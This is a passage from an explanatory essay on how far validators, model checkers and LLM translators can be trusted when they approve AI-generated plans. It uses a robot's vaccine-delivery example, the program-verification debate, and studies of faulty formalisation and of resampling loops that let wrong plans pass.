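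Some criteria, such as the temperature of the vaccine, are left out of the formal description. VAL could have handled temperature, as it did the battery charge of the Beagle 2 lander, but the requirement has to be written carefully. Suppose the vaccine starts at 5 °C, warms by 0.1 °C a minute outside a refrigerator, and spoils above 8 °C. Someone adds a rule that it must stay below 8 °C throughout the plan. The box is off the shelf for at most ten minutes, so VAL calculates that the vaccine reaches 6 °C at most, and the plan passes again. But VAL doesn't check any states after the last action, and the vaccine spoils on the clinic floor some twenty minutes later. A better rule would require the plan to end with the box in the clinic's refrigerator, which would mean adding new facts and probably a new action to the description.

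Writing the specification takes skill, and language models often get it wrong. Dantas and colleagues conclude that this step is the bottleneck in making agents' plans safe.

### Whether a proof can show that a plan will work

All these gaps lie between a formal description and the world. In the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists argued over the same kind of gap in *program verification*, which is mathematically proving that a computer program meets its specification. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that the field rested on an ambiguity between algorithms and programs running on a machine. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a proof can't guarantee what a running program will do, because the program is a physical cause.

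The corresponding argument about plans has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A validator's pass proves something about formal objects: an action model, a starting state, a goal and a list of actions.
2. The robot's delivery is a series of physical events in a building.
3. The proof applies to those events only if the formal objects match the building in the relevant respects.
4. No proof about the formal objects can establish that they match. People have to find that out by observation, which can be mistaken.
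5. Therefore, no proof alone establishes that the delivery will succeed.

Smith's essay supports the fourth premise. He distinguishes the relation between a program and a model of the world from the relation between that model and the world. Mathematical logic has a detailed theory of the first relation, but he argues that the second has none. A model has to leave things out to be usable, but an action takes place in the world, including the parts the model left out. For example, on October 5, 1960, the early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, a possibility the designers hadn't predicted. Proving that the program met its specification would not have prevented the alarm. The people who assessed it decided against a counterattack partly because the Soviet leader,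 Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight other verification researchers (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous." They wrote that he had attacked a position nobody held, since the field did not promise an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied in print that Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, had promised one. He also said that people shouldn't pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform, but denied having claimed that it was useless.

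A quotation from Hoare shows how easily the two sides could misunderstand each other. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise quoted him as writing that one can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. A reader, the mathematician Richard Dudley, pointed out that the quotation omitted the words "in any given environment". Barwise acknowledged the omission but replied that "environment" was itself ambiguous. If it means the computer's physical surroundings, Fetzer is right that no such proof is possible. If it means a mathematical description of those surroundings, a proof is possible but only as useful as the description is accurate. The sentence "VAL has proved that the box will reach the clinic" is ambiguous in the same way.

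The argument's conclusion is therefore less controversial than the letters suggest. Nancy Leveson, who signed the attack on Fetzer, later wrote, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that almost all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Everyone accepts that a proof isn't enough by itself, but they disagree about how much it is worth.

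#### What a conditional guarantee is worth

Barwise's main reply to Fetzer is that the same gap exists wherever people apply mathematics to the world. Nobody can prove mathematically that the equations for a satellite's orbit describe the actual satellite, yet people have good reason to trust them. If Fetzer's argument made verification worthless, it would make most engineering calculations worthless too. Trust in either should depend on how strong the evidence is that the description fits.

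Engineers understand the computers they build, so there is good evidence that they can describe them accurately. Barwise thought that describing a computer's surroundings and users was far harder, and that modeling the solar system would be "a piece of cake" by comparison. He wrote that many supposed bugs come from situations nobody anticipated. His reply therefore gives more reason to trust the validator than to trust the plan. There is good evidence that VAL correctly applies the rules it receives, but those rules are about doors, nurses and vaccine, which are much harder to describe accurately than a computer.

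In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) gives two specifications for a program that directs landings at an airport. The *illocutionary* specification concerns what the program tells the pilots, such as clearing an airplane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. The *perlocutionary* specification is that the airplanes land safely. The terms come from the philosophy of language, where they separate commanding someone to do something from getting the person to do it. Whether the program meets the illocutionary specification is a purely mathematical question. Safe landings also depend on sensors, radios, obedient pilots, working airplanes and the absence of other traffic, so proving the perlocutionary specification mathematically requires a theory of all those things.

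McCarthy wanted people to write both specifications and prove that, given such a theory, meeting the first leads to meeting the second. For the vaccine, someone would have to argue from "the box is in the clinic" to "the children get a vaccine that works". That argument obviously fails without refrigeration, so trying to write it out might have revealed the missing requirement before the delivery.

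A guarantee with conditions can also help people find faults. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, proposes stating the specification of a system as "either the hardware has failed or $P$", where $P$ is what the program is supposed to do. If the system satisfies that specification and $P$ still doesn't happen, the owner should call a hardware engineer and leave the programmers alone. In the same way, VAL's pass supports the statement

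$$(A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge A_k) \Rightarrow \text{the box is in the clinic}$$

where each $A$ is an assumption about the building or the robot, such as "the clinic door stays open". If the robot follows the plan and the box doesn't arrive, at least one assumption was false. Someone should look at the door, because the order of the steps is not at fault.

The qualification problem makes it hard to state every assumption behind a passed check, because any list of specific assumptions will omit some obstacle. Adding the assumption that nothing else interferes would complete the list, but nobody can check that assumption in advance.

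Ladkin concedes that there is no similar device for faulty requirements, and the vaccine example shows why. The door stayed open, the starting facts were right and the box arrived, so the conditional guarantee held in full even though the vaccine spoiled.

He is more critical of Smith's view that every abstraction does some violence to its subject. "My jacket is red" is true whether or not the speaker mentions its size, and "the hand is empty when the robot opens the door" is true whether or not anyone mentions the temperature of the vaccine. An omission can harm an explanation in two ways. If the action model leaves out the self-closing door, the explanation contains a false claim about the building. Leaving out the temperature makes no claim false, but a reader who takes the explanation as a reason to expect usable vaccine will be wrong.

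In the mailing-list message *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) also refutes the sweeping version of Fetzer's claim that program verification is impossible. The counterexample is a specification logically equivalent to "true". Any program meets it, and the proof takes one step. But the specification requires nothing of the program, so the proof gives nobody a reason to rely on the program.

The best reason to value a conditional guarantee is that it removes whole classes of error. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) describes asking Gerwin Klein how people test seL4, a fully verified operating system core. They still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it doesn't cover, speed, and how the system works with other software. They also test whether the verified functions are the ones they intended. Paulson reports that the evidence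 suggests people don't find bugs in verified code. He mentions a study of compilers, the programs that translate source code for a machine, which found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert. This is a brief report from a supporter of verification, not a systematic count, but if proofs work, one would expect the remaining errors to be in the parts they don't cover.

Testing alone is a poor substitute for verification. Paulson notes that an experienced driver can judge from a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill, but a computer system may behave like a car that explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. One successful delivery shows that the plan worked that day, while a pass from VAL applies to every delivery for which the action model and the starting facts are accurate.

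### Measuring coverage

A system's builders can test whether a particular requirement affects the checker's result, though nobody can count all the requirements that matter.

#### Planting faults

One method is to spoil a good plan on purpose and see whether the checker notices. The score is the share of harmful changes that it catches:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{harmful changes caught}}{\text{harmful changes made}}$$

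A program can make nine simple changes to the door-first plan by deleting any one of its five steps or swapping any one of its four pairs of neighboring steps. All nine ruin the plan, and VAL catches them all, so the score is 100%. Suppose a pharmacist then adds three more: leaving the box in the clinic for an hour, setting it down beside a heater, and taking a box that has expired. VAL catches none of these, because the action model represents them all the same way as the original plan. The score drops to 9 out of 12, or 75%, even though VAL hasn't changed, so the score depends heavily on who chooses the faults.

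The same method can test whether the rules are in place. The action model has nine preconditions: two for moving, two for opening a door, three for picking up the box and two for putting it down. Only eight make a difference, because the rule that the hand must be empty before a pick-up is redundant. The hand is full only when it is holding the box, and then there is no box in the room to pick up.

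Suppose someone deletes these preconditions one at a time, restoring each before deleting the next, and reruns VAL on the three plans in the log. Without the rule that the door must be open, VAL passes the no-door plan. Without the rule that opening a door takes an empty hand, it passes the box-first plan. Deleting any of the other six changes none of the verdicts, so the log wouldn't show whether the action model's author had forgotten one of them. The log tests two of the eight preconditions, or 25%. The builders can raise this share by writing a faulty plan for each remaining precondition, such as one in which the robot tries to pick up the box from the office.

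#### Detecting vacuous passes

A rule of the form "if this happens, then that must hold" passes automatically when the first part never happens. This is a *vacuous pass*. In symbols, a plan with states $s_0, \dots, s_n$ satisfies "if $A$, then $B$" when every state in which $A$ holds is also one in which $B$ holds. The pass is vacuous if

$$s_i \not\models A \quad \text{for every } i = 0, \dots, n$$

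The door-first plan has six states, counting the start. Suppose the clinic adds four rules and the plan satisfies them all.

| Rule | States in which the situation arises |
|---|---|
| If the robot is holding the box, it is not in the office | 2 |
| If the robot is in the clinic, the clinic door is open | 2 |
| If the box is in the office, the robot is there to guard it | 0 |
| If the vaccine is too warm, the robot has called a nurse | 0 |

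Only two of the four passes tested the plan's behavior, so a report that the plan satisfied all four safety rules would be true but misleading. A program can detect vacuous passes by replacing the second part of each rule with something impossible and running the check again. Any rule that still passes was passing vacuously.

A vacuous pass can be harmless. The rule about guarding the box passes legitimately because this plan never takes the box to the office. Another plan could take it there, and the rule would then apply. No plan can trigger the rule about warm vaccine, because the action model has no action that warms anything. A search through the states the robot can reach would distinguish the two cases. If a rule's situation can't arise under any plan, the rule offers no protection, and someone should find out what the action model is missing.

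#### Counting versions of the action model

Sometimes the author of an action model knows which parts are uncertain. The author can list the doubtful preconditions and effects, and a program can check the plan under every combination. With $K$ doubtful items there are $2^K$ complete versions of the action model, and the plan's *robustness* is the share of them under which it works:

$$\text{robustness}(\pi) = \frac{\text{number of versions under which } \pi \text{ is valid}}{2^K}$$

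Suppose the author isn't sure whether opening the clinic door takes a free hand, and also suspects that picking up the box takes long enough for the door to swing shut. Each of these could be true or false, which gives four versions.

| Opening takes a free hand | Door shuts during the pick-up | Door-first plan | Box-first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Yes | No | Works | Fails |
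| No | Yes | Fails | Works |
| No | No | Works | Works |

Each plan works under two of the four versions, so its robustness is 50%. Under the original action model, VAL passed the door-first plan and rejected the box-first plan, with no sign that the verdicts depended on two guesses.

Treating all versions as equally likely is crude. If the author is 90% sure that opening the door takes a free hand and thinks there is a 20% chance that the door shuts by itself, the door-first plan has an 80% chance of working and the box-first plan 10%. The author should find out whether the door shuts by itself, since that decides whether the better plan works. If both suspicions are correct, no plan works for a robot with one hand. The robot needs the door open while it holds the box, but the door shuts while it picks up the box, and reopening the door takes a free hand.

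Each doubtful item doubles the number of versions. Twenty items give more than a million versions, so a program would normally test a random sample.

#### Requirements that nobody thought of

Each of these measures relies on a set of faults, rules or doubts that people wrote down. If nobody thinks of temperature, none of them will include it. The vaccine would then spoil even if the door-first plan caught every planted fault, passed every rule for a good reason and worked under every version of the action model.

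Carrying out the plan can reveal what the description left out. Smith points out that people often learn how good their model was only when they act on it. To learn this way, they must be able to sense the problem and revise the model, and their mistakes must be small enough to recover from. The clinic could meet those conditions with a trial delivery of expired vaccine and a thermometer in the box, though only someone who already suspected a temperature problem would think to include the thermometer. Barwise warns that a critical system may not allow a second attempt.

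Asking more people and programs what a plan requires takes less effort. McCarthy recommends redundant specifications as a guard against a formal description that misses what the customer wanted. A nurse and a programmer could each list what a successful delivery requires, and any item on only one list would deserve a closer look. Kambhampati and colleagues used a language model, with light human supervision, to list the kinds of critic that a travel plan needs. A language model asked how a vaccine delivery could fail even though the box arrives would very likely mention refrigeration. Nobody could rely on its list to be complete, but a person could easily cross out a wrong suggestion.

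## How wrong plans pass: faulty formal rules and repeated tries

A checker can only test a requirement written in a form it can read. *Formalization* is the translation of a wish, rule or plan from ordinary language into such a form. Some systems leave this to a language model. If the translation is weaker than the original, even a sound checker will pass plans that the user would have rejected. A planning loop makes this worse because it keeps producing candidates until one passes.

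### Problem files that describe another problem

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) tests how well language models translate planning tasks from English into PDDL. Its benchmark has 145,918 pairs, each with an English description and a correct problem file. The tasks involve restacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The model receives the description and the domain file and must write the problem file.

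Comparing the text of two files doesn't show whether they describe the same problem. In the vaccine delivery, adding "the hand is empty" to the goal changes nothing, because the box is in the clinic only after the robot has put it down, but adding "the robot is in the clinic" changes the problem, since the robot could otherwise deliver the box and leave. So Zuo and colleagues wrote a program that turns both files into graphs of objects and facts, adds to each goal all the facts that must hold whenever the goal is met, and then tries to match the graphs. They prove that it finds a match if and only if the two files describe the same problem.

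GPT-4o, with no extra training for the task, wrote files that a program could read in 96.1% of cases. A planner could solve 94.4% of the files, but only 24.8% described the right problem. About 74% of the solvable files therefore described the wrong problem, and for each of these a planner could have found a plan that VAL would have passed. The highest share of files describing the right problem was 34.2%, from Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model that Zuo and colleagues had trained further on their own examples.

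These figures probably overstate the danger. Many of the errors came from language models adding object types to files for domains that don't use them, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. Calling the box an object of type "box" breaks a formatting rule but doesn't change where the robot goes. The figures also come from 2024 models. Dantas and colleagues still relied on both percentages in 2026 when they called specification the bottleneck, though they gave most of their main claims the lowest grade of certainty because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

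The language models did worse when the description summarized a situation, as in "invert each stack", than when it listed every fact. This should worry anyone who builds a loop for ordinary users, because people usually describe what they want in summary.

### Right verdicts from wrong translations

A stronger language model makes far fewer errors of form. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate plans for a *model checker*, a program that searches the possible runs of a formal description for one that breaks a rule.

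Each language model received a plan from PlanBench, a set of planning tasks for language models, along with one worked example of a translation. It had to turn the facts into variables and the actions into changes to those variables. It also wrote the goal as the rule $\mathbf{F}(\text{goal})$ in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for rules about time in which $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every point". For comparison, the same models judged the plans without translating them.

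| Method | Unreadable translations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with model checker | 34.61% | 59.19% | 45.54% | 51.48% |
| GPT-4o judging directly | – | 97.00% | 67.99% | 79.95% |
| GPT-5 with model checker | 6.87% | 99.44% | 93.34% | 96.30% |
| GPT-5 judging directly | – | 99.65% | 99.65% | 99.65% |

*Precision* is the share of passed plans that were valid, *recall* is the share of valid plans that passed, and F1 combines the two:

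$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The scores leave out unreadable translations. GPT-5's verdicts with the model checker were 95.89% accurate, but accuracy falls to about 89% if unreadable translations count as errors.

Both language models did better without the formal check, so on these tasks the translation introduced more errors than the model checker removed. But a direct verdict provides no record of states and tests to use in an explanation.

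The record from the model checker may not be reliable either. Ramani and colleagues report that some of GPT-5's translations passed although they did not fully capture the original plan's intent. A verdict is only "valid" or "invalid", so it can be right by luck. A translator might leave the second step out of the door-first plan and list the clinic door as open at the start. Both the shortened plan and the original are valid, so the verdict counts as correct. But an explanation built on the trace would wrongly tell the user that the clinic door was open from the beginning. The F1 of 96.3% measures how far to trust the verdict. An explanation depends more on how often the translations are faithful, which Ramani and colleagues did not measure and leave to later work.

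### Action models from faulty descriptions

Sometimes the English text is wrong. In *Extracting Verified Action Theories from Informal Specifications via Explanation-Guided Refinement* (KR 2026), Vasileiou, Nguyen and colleagues deliberately corrupted the descriptions of six planning domains. They removed preconditions and effects at random, added wrong ones or negated existing ones, at three levels of damage ranging from 40% to 80% of the preconditions and effects. GPT-5.2 then wrote an action model from each corrupted description.

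The action model was tested on 20 tasks, ten solvable and ten unsolvable. An overly strict action model fails some solvable tasks, while an overly permissive one finds "solutions" to unsolvable ones. When a task failed, a program found a minimal set of constraints responsible for the failure, like the minimal cores that explain why a request is impossible. The language model then revised the action model, for up to ten rounds.

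With this feedback, the final action model passed all 20 tasks in 15 of the 18 combinations of domain and damage. When the feedback included only which task had failed, the final model passed all 20 in just 3 combinations. In most of the 15 where it did not, it rejected all the impossible tasks but could solve none of the solvable ones, which is the same score an action model would get if the robot couldn't do anything under it.

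Detailed objections helped language models much less when they were revising plans. Action models may be different because a fault in one can be far from where its effects appear. If a task has no solution, the cause could be any precondition of any action.

The worst results came from Mystery, a domain equivalent to Blocks World but with names like "harmony" and "feast". At the two lower levels of damage, the final action models solved all ten solvable tasks but rejected only six of the impossible ones at one level and three at the other. A validator using these overly permissive models would have passed plans that can't work. Vasileiou and colleagues suspect that the odd names kept GPT-5.2 from using what it had learned in training about stacking blocks. If they are right, the success in other domains came partly from the language model filling gaps in the description with such knowledge,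 which would help less with the unwritten rules of a particular clinic.

Passing 20 tasks doesn't prove that an action model is right, because a missing precondition shows up only if some task depends on it. Suppose the robot's action model lacks the rule that opening a door takes a free hand. Tasks that only require reaching a situation won't reveal this, because the robot can reach the same situations under the rule by putting the box down, opening the door and picking the box up again. To reveal the missing rule, a test has to limit the number of steps. If the robot starts in the storeroom holding the box and the clinic door is closed, carrying the box into the clinic takes four actions with the rule, so a program that finds a two-action plan shows that the rule is missing. Whoever writes such a test must already know the rule.

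### The snack rule

*U-Define* is a planning tool that lets users type strict rules in English and has a model checker enforce them. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluated its two translators, one for the rules and one for the plans. In their table, "accuracy" is 83.12% for rules and 97.4% for plans, but neither number is the percentage of translations that were correct.

The 83.12% is an average similarity between strings of characters. Lee and colleagues took 36 rules that users had written, made a reference translation of each, and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the tool's version into theirs. A common way to make this a percentage is

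$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer string}}$$

This similarity score compares spelling, not meaning. Suppose a clinic's rule is `G(!box_on_floor)`, which means that the box is never on the floor. Deleting the exclamation mark changes the rule to say that the box is always on the floor, yet the two strings are 94% similar. In one of the tool's real translations, the fact `pack_long_sleeve_shirts` became `pack_long_sleeve_shirts_for_air_conditioned_spaces`. These names are only 46% similar, although the longer one would be harmless if the translated plan used it too.

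Lee and colleagues also sorted the errors by hand and found 13 wrong names, four names with unneeded additions, and four translations that had lost a logical connective such as "and". If each error was in a different rule, only 15 of the 36 rules (42%) matched the reference. Many of the naming errors would be easy to repair, but the lost connectives are more serious because they change what the rule requires.

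The 97.4% comes from three plans with 55 steps in all. Each plan scored between 96% and 98.3%, so none matched its reference exactly. In one, the step of dicing tomatoes and basil became general preparation and mixing. An explanation based on that record would be wrong about what the cook does at that step.

One of the four lost connectives was in a rule for a dinner party, that the cook must get at least one snack during the cooking. The correct translation and the tool's version were

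$$\mathbf{F}(\text{cooking} \wedge \text{snack}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbf{F}(\text{snack})$$

The first formula requires a moment at which the cooking is under way and the cook gets a snack. The second requires only that the cook gets a snack at some point. The following plan satisfies the second but not the first:

| Time | What happens | Cooking | Snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | The cook arrives | No | No |
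| 4:15 | The cooking starts | Yes | No |
| 6:00 | The cooking ends and the guests eat | No | No |
| 6:15 | The cook gets a snack | No | Yes |

The model checker finds "yes" in the last column and passes the plan, even though the cook works for almost two hours without food. The checker did test the plan against a rule, so the pass isn't vacuous, but the rule wasn't the one the user wrote. If the interface prints the user's original sentence with a check mark beside it, the user reads a false statement. The interface could truthfully print "The cook gets a snack at some point."

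Even the correct formula can pass a wrong plan, such as one with a snack at 4:10, before the cooking. If the translated plan makes "snack" true only at the moment of eating, the formula rejects the plan. But if "snack" stays true from then on because nothing has undone it, it is still true at 4:15 and the formula passes the plan. A rule's meaning depends on how the plan's translator uses the words in it, which someone who reads only the formula can't see.

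If a translator omits a requirement, any plan that satisfies the correct formula also satisfies the weaker one, so the omission never causes a good plan to fail. Errors that make the formula too strict are easier to notice. If a translator turns "when the oven is on, someone is in the kitchen" into "someone is always in the kitchen", the checker rejects sensible plans and the user starts asking why.

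### Showing the rule to the user

U-Define translates each formal rule back into English and asks the user to accept or delete it. For the snack rule, the user might read "at some point, a snack is given". An attentive user would notice that the cooking is missing, but someone approving their tenth rule might not, because the sentence is true of the plan they have in mind.

The step can also fail before the user reads anything. If the language model that translates the formula back into English has also seen the original request, it may write "a snack is given during the cooking" because that is what the user meant. The English would then match the request even though the formula is wrong. To prevent this, the system should give that language model only the formula and the meaning of each name in it. A fixed template would be safer still, since it can't add a condition that the formula lacks.

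Reading rules back to users in English did not solve the problem in practice. Six of the 12 everyday users who tried U-Define were frustrated because the tool had misread a rule or missed a violation. Lee and colleagues do not report how many of the misread rules users had approved, so it isn't clear whether users overlooked the errors or the English versions didn't show them.

A concrete case would probably be easier to judge than a restated rule. The system could search for an odd plan that satisfies the formula and ask, "Would it be all right if the cook got the snack after dinner?" A program could also compare the request with the formula and flag that cooking appears in the request but not in the formula. Both methods would catch this error, though neither would catch every error.

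### What repeated tries do

A weakened rule leaves a gap through which some bad plans pass. How often a user receives one also depends on how many bad plans the language model proposes. Call a plan good if it does what the user needs. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are good and $f$ the share of bad candidates that the checker passes. If it passes every good plan, then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

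If only 2% of candidate plans for a hard task are good, and a checker passes every good plan and one bad plan in ten, most of the plans it accepts will be bad. Out of 1,000 candidates, all 20 good plans pass, and so do 98 of the 980 bad ones. Only 20 of the 118 accepted plans, or about 17%, are good, although the checker rejects 90% of bad plans.

The 99.44% precision of GPT-5 with the model checker also depends on the share of valid plans in the test, which was more than half. The published scores imply that the method passed only about 0.7% of the invalid plans. But if only 2% of the plans had been valid, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 72%.

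A loop that stops at the first pass turns these shares into outcomes for the user. Let $s = p + (1-p)f$ be the chance that any one candidate passes. With up to $N$ independent tries,

$$P(\text{user gets a bad plan}) = \frac{(1-p)f}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

For a good plan, $p$ replaces $(1-p)f$ at the top of the fraction. With $p = 0.02$ and $f = 0.1$, the results are:

| Tries allowed | Good plan | Bad plan marked as passed | No plan |
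|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.8% | 88.2% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 38.7% | 53.4% |
| 10 | 12.1% | 59.4% | 28.5% |
| 15 | 14.4% | 70.4% | 15.2% |

However many tries the loop makes, 17% of the plans the user receives are good. More tries make it less likely that the loop returns nothing, but most of the additional plans it returns are bad. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general version of the formula that also covers checkers that reject some good plans. The success rate rises with $N$ toward the checker's precision but never exceeds it.

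If $f$ is zero, the ceiling is 100% and extra tries do no harm. A sound checker has $f = 0$ for the requirements it checks. But "good" here means good for the user, so VAL's $f$ is above zero whenever the action model leaves out something that matters to the user.

The calculation assumes that every candidate has the same chance of being good, that the tries are independent, and that $f$ stays the same, none of which is quite true.

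### Why late passes are less trustworthy

Because tasks differ in difficulty, repeated tries solve fewer of them than the average solve rate suggests. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The figure based on its measured solve rates is only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

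The outcome in the table gets worse when some tasks are easier than others. Suppose the 2% of good candidates all come from one easy task in every 50, and the language model never solves the other 49. Even with fifteen tries, the loop then produces a good plan only 2% of the time, and a bad plan marked as passed about 78% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming. They had language models write up to 200 programs for each task, or 1,000 for one weak model, and accepted a program if it passed the small set of tests that came with the benchmark. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to identify the accepted programs that were wrong. The share of wrong programs among those accepted grew with the number of tries, because the models solved the easy tasks early and left the hard ones,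 where a wrong program was more likely to pass the small set of tests. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for some other models.

Stroebl and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model, using values they estimated for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model gets them right 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it gets those right 13% of the time. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. With these values, a program that passes on the first try is right about 84% of the time. Because each rejection is evidence that the task is hard, a program that first passes on the second try is right 58% of the time, and one that first passes on the fifth try is right 38% of the time.

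*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had passed, they found a higher share of wrong answers for problems that had needed more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated that share.

VAL produces the same validation trace for a plan whether it is the first candidate or the fifteenth, yet the fifteenth is probably less trustworthy if the checker has gaps. The loop's log records the number of rejected candidates, so an explanation can include it.

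The harm done by a bad plan determines when the loop should stop. If it does $c$ times as much harm as a good plan does good, another try is worthwhile only when

$$P(\text{next try gives a good pass}) > c \times P(\text{next try gives a bad pass})$$

For Llama 3.1 8B with $c = 1$, this holds for the first two tries and fails at the third. In the experiments of Stroebl and colleagues, when a bad program did four times as much harm as a good one did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four language models shown. At higher ratios of harm to good, the best number was sometimes zero. These results ignore the price of computing, which would lower the limits further. They come from short programs and 2024 language models, so the exact numbers won't carry over to planning.

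### Stronger language models

A stronger language model raises $p$, which helps a great deal. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. In many cases, a weak model could not have matched the accuracy of a single try from GPT-4o, however many tries it had.

Stronger language models may also raise $f$. Iyengar found on three sets of programming tasks that a more capable model's wrong programs were more likely to pass. This is consistent with the other result. If $p$ rises from 2% to 90% while $f$ rises from 10% to 30%, the share of accepted plans that are good rises from 17% to 97%, so the user is far better off even though the check catches a smaller share of the bad plans.

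### What feedback changes

Planning loops usually send the checker's objections back to the model, so its tries aren't independent. If the checker objects that the robot's hand is full, for example, the model's next plan is more likely to have its steps in the right order. Such feedback raises $p$, the chance that a plan is correct. If it raised $p$ from 2% to 10% and left $f$, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong plan, at 10%, the share of accepted plans that are correct would rise from 17% to 53%.

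The checker's objections cover only what it tests. A language model that revises its plan to satisfy them removes the faults the checker detects but may leave the others in place. Its bad plans then pass more often. If $p$, the share of candidate plans that are good, rises to 10% and $f$, the share of bad candidates that pass, rises to 50%, only about 18% of accepted plans are good. Feedback makes an accepted plan more trustworthy only if it raises the odds that a candidate is good, $p/(1-p)$, by a larger factor than it raises $f$.

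In household experiments by Raman and colleagues, telling the simulated agent the cause of a failure helped it get past more errors but hardly changed the share of plans that people judged correct. This suggests that repeated tries with feedback can let wrong plans pass. Stroebl and colleagues resampled without feedback, so their results don't show how large the effect is with feedback.

A benchmark can hide wrong passes when the same rules serve as both critic and scoring code, because every plan that passes also counts as correct and $f$ appears to be zero. Gundawar and colleagues used a calendar benchmark's scoring code, after correcting it, as one of their critics. Their results therefore measure how often the loop satisfies those rules, not how often people could have used the schedule. Stroebl and colleagues could measure wrong passes only because they had a second, stricter set of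 tests.

### Adding another checker

A second checker can help more than extra tries. If each checker passes one bad plan in ten, independently of the other, the two together pass one in a hundred. With $p$ still at 2%, about 67% of accepted plans are then good. If half of the bad plans that pass the first checker also pass the second, only 29% are.

Language models used as judges often share their mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority vote made judging worse on these problems, because it raised the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Voting did not have this effect on a set of science questions. Two validators that read the same faulty action model share all its gaps, so the second protects only against bugs in the first. For the vaccine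 delivery, a checker that works from a separately written description, or a nurse who reads the plan, is more likely to catch what VAL misses.

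## What each kind of checker allows an explanation to claim

Other kinds of checkers can catch faults that VAL misses, and their results support different claims. Suppose five checkers examine the vaccine delivery and none finds a fault. The table gives the strongest claim an explanation could truthfully make from each result.

| Checker | Strongest true sentence |
|---|---|
| Validator | Under this action model and these starting facts, the robot can carry out all five steps, and the box ends up in the clinic. |
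| Model checker | No run of the plan, as encoded, breaks any of the four rules on the clinic's list. |
| Simulator | The box reached the clinic in all 100 simulated runs under these settings. |
| Sensor | At 9:06, the camera detected the box on the clinic floor. |
| Language model as judge | A language model read the plan and judged it acceptable. |

The validator's sentence covers all five steps, but only as the action model describes them. The camera's sentence covers one fact about the real clinic at one moment. Neither supports an explanation that merges them into "the delivery is verified."

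### Validators and who checks them

An explanation that relies on a validator's result assumes that the validator works. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found a bug that could make VAL accept wrong plans. In their example, an action needs the fact `(P OA OB)`, but the state contains only `(P O AOB)`. VAL treated the two as the same fact, apparently because the objects' names spell the same thing when run together.

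Suppose a building has rooms named A, AB, B and BB. The door between A and BB is open, and the door between AB and B is closed. With a bug like this, VAL could pass a plan in which the robot walks through the closed door. An explanation that cited the trace correctly would then be wrong even about the action model.

VAL also rejected some valid plans that contained an action with no preconditions, and it crashed on 111 competition problems. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs, so newer versions may not have them. The wrong verdicts had never shown up on the competition problems, so correct verdicts on standard problems are weak evidence that a validator is correct.

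They therefore wrote a validator and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, four years before Abdulaziz and Koller did the same for plans with timed actions. Their definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding code in VAL. A person can read the definition and rely on the proof that the optimized program follows it. On most of the competition problems, their validator was about as fast as VAL.

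Someone still has to judge whether the definition captures what PDDL means. Abdulaziz and Lammich tested theirs by proving things that ought to follow from it, for example that a well-formed plan never leads to a state with undeclared facts. But parts of PDDL are ambiguous. Abdulaziz and Koller mention that a declaration placing a type under "either" of two others can be interpreted in several ways. Two validators could each be correct by their own definition and disagree about the same plan, so an explanation should name the validator.

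Proving the validator correct makes the sentence in the table more certain but doesn't widen its scope. "Verified" in "verified validator" describes the program, but a reader could easily think it describes the delivery.

Claims that no plan exists need the same care. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz tested a leading planner against a translation of planning problems into logic that had been proven correct, and found that the planner sometimes wrongly reported that a problem had no solution of a certain length. If the clinic's system relied on such a planner, it might tell a user that no five-step delivery exists when one does. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends the use of checkers proven correct to claims that a problem with timed actions has no solution at all.

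### Model checkers

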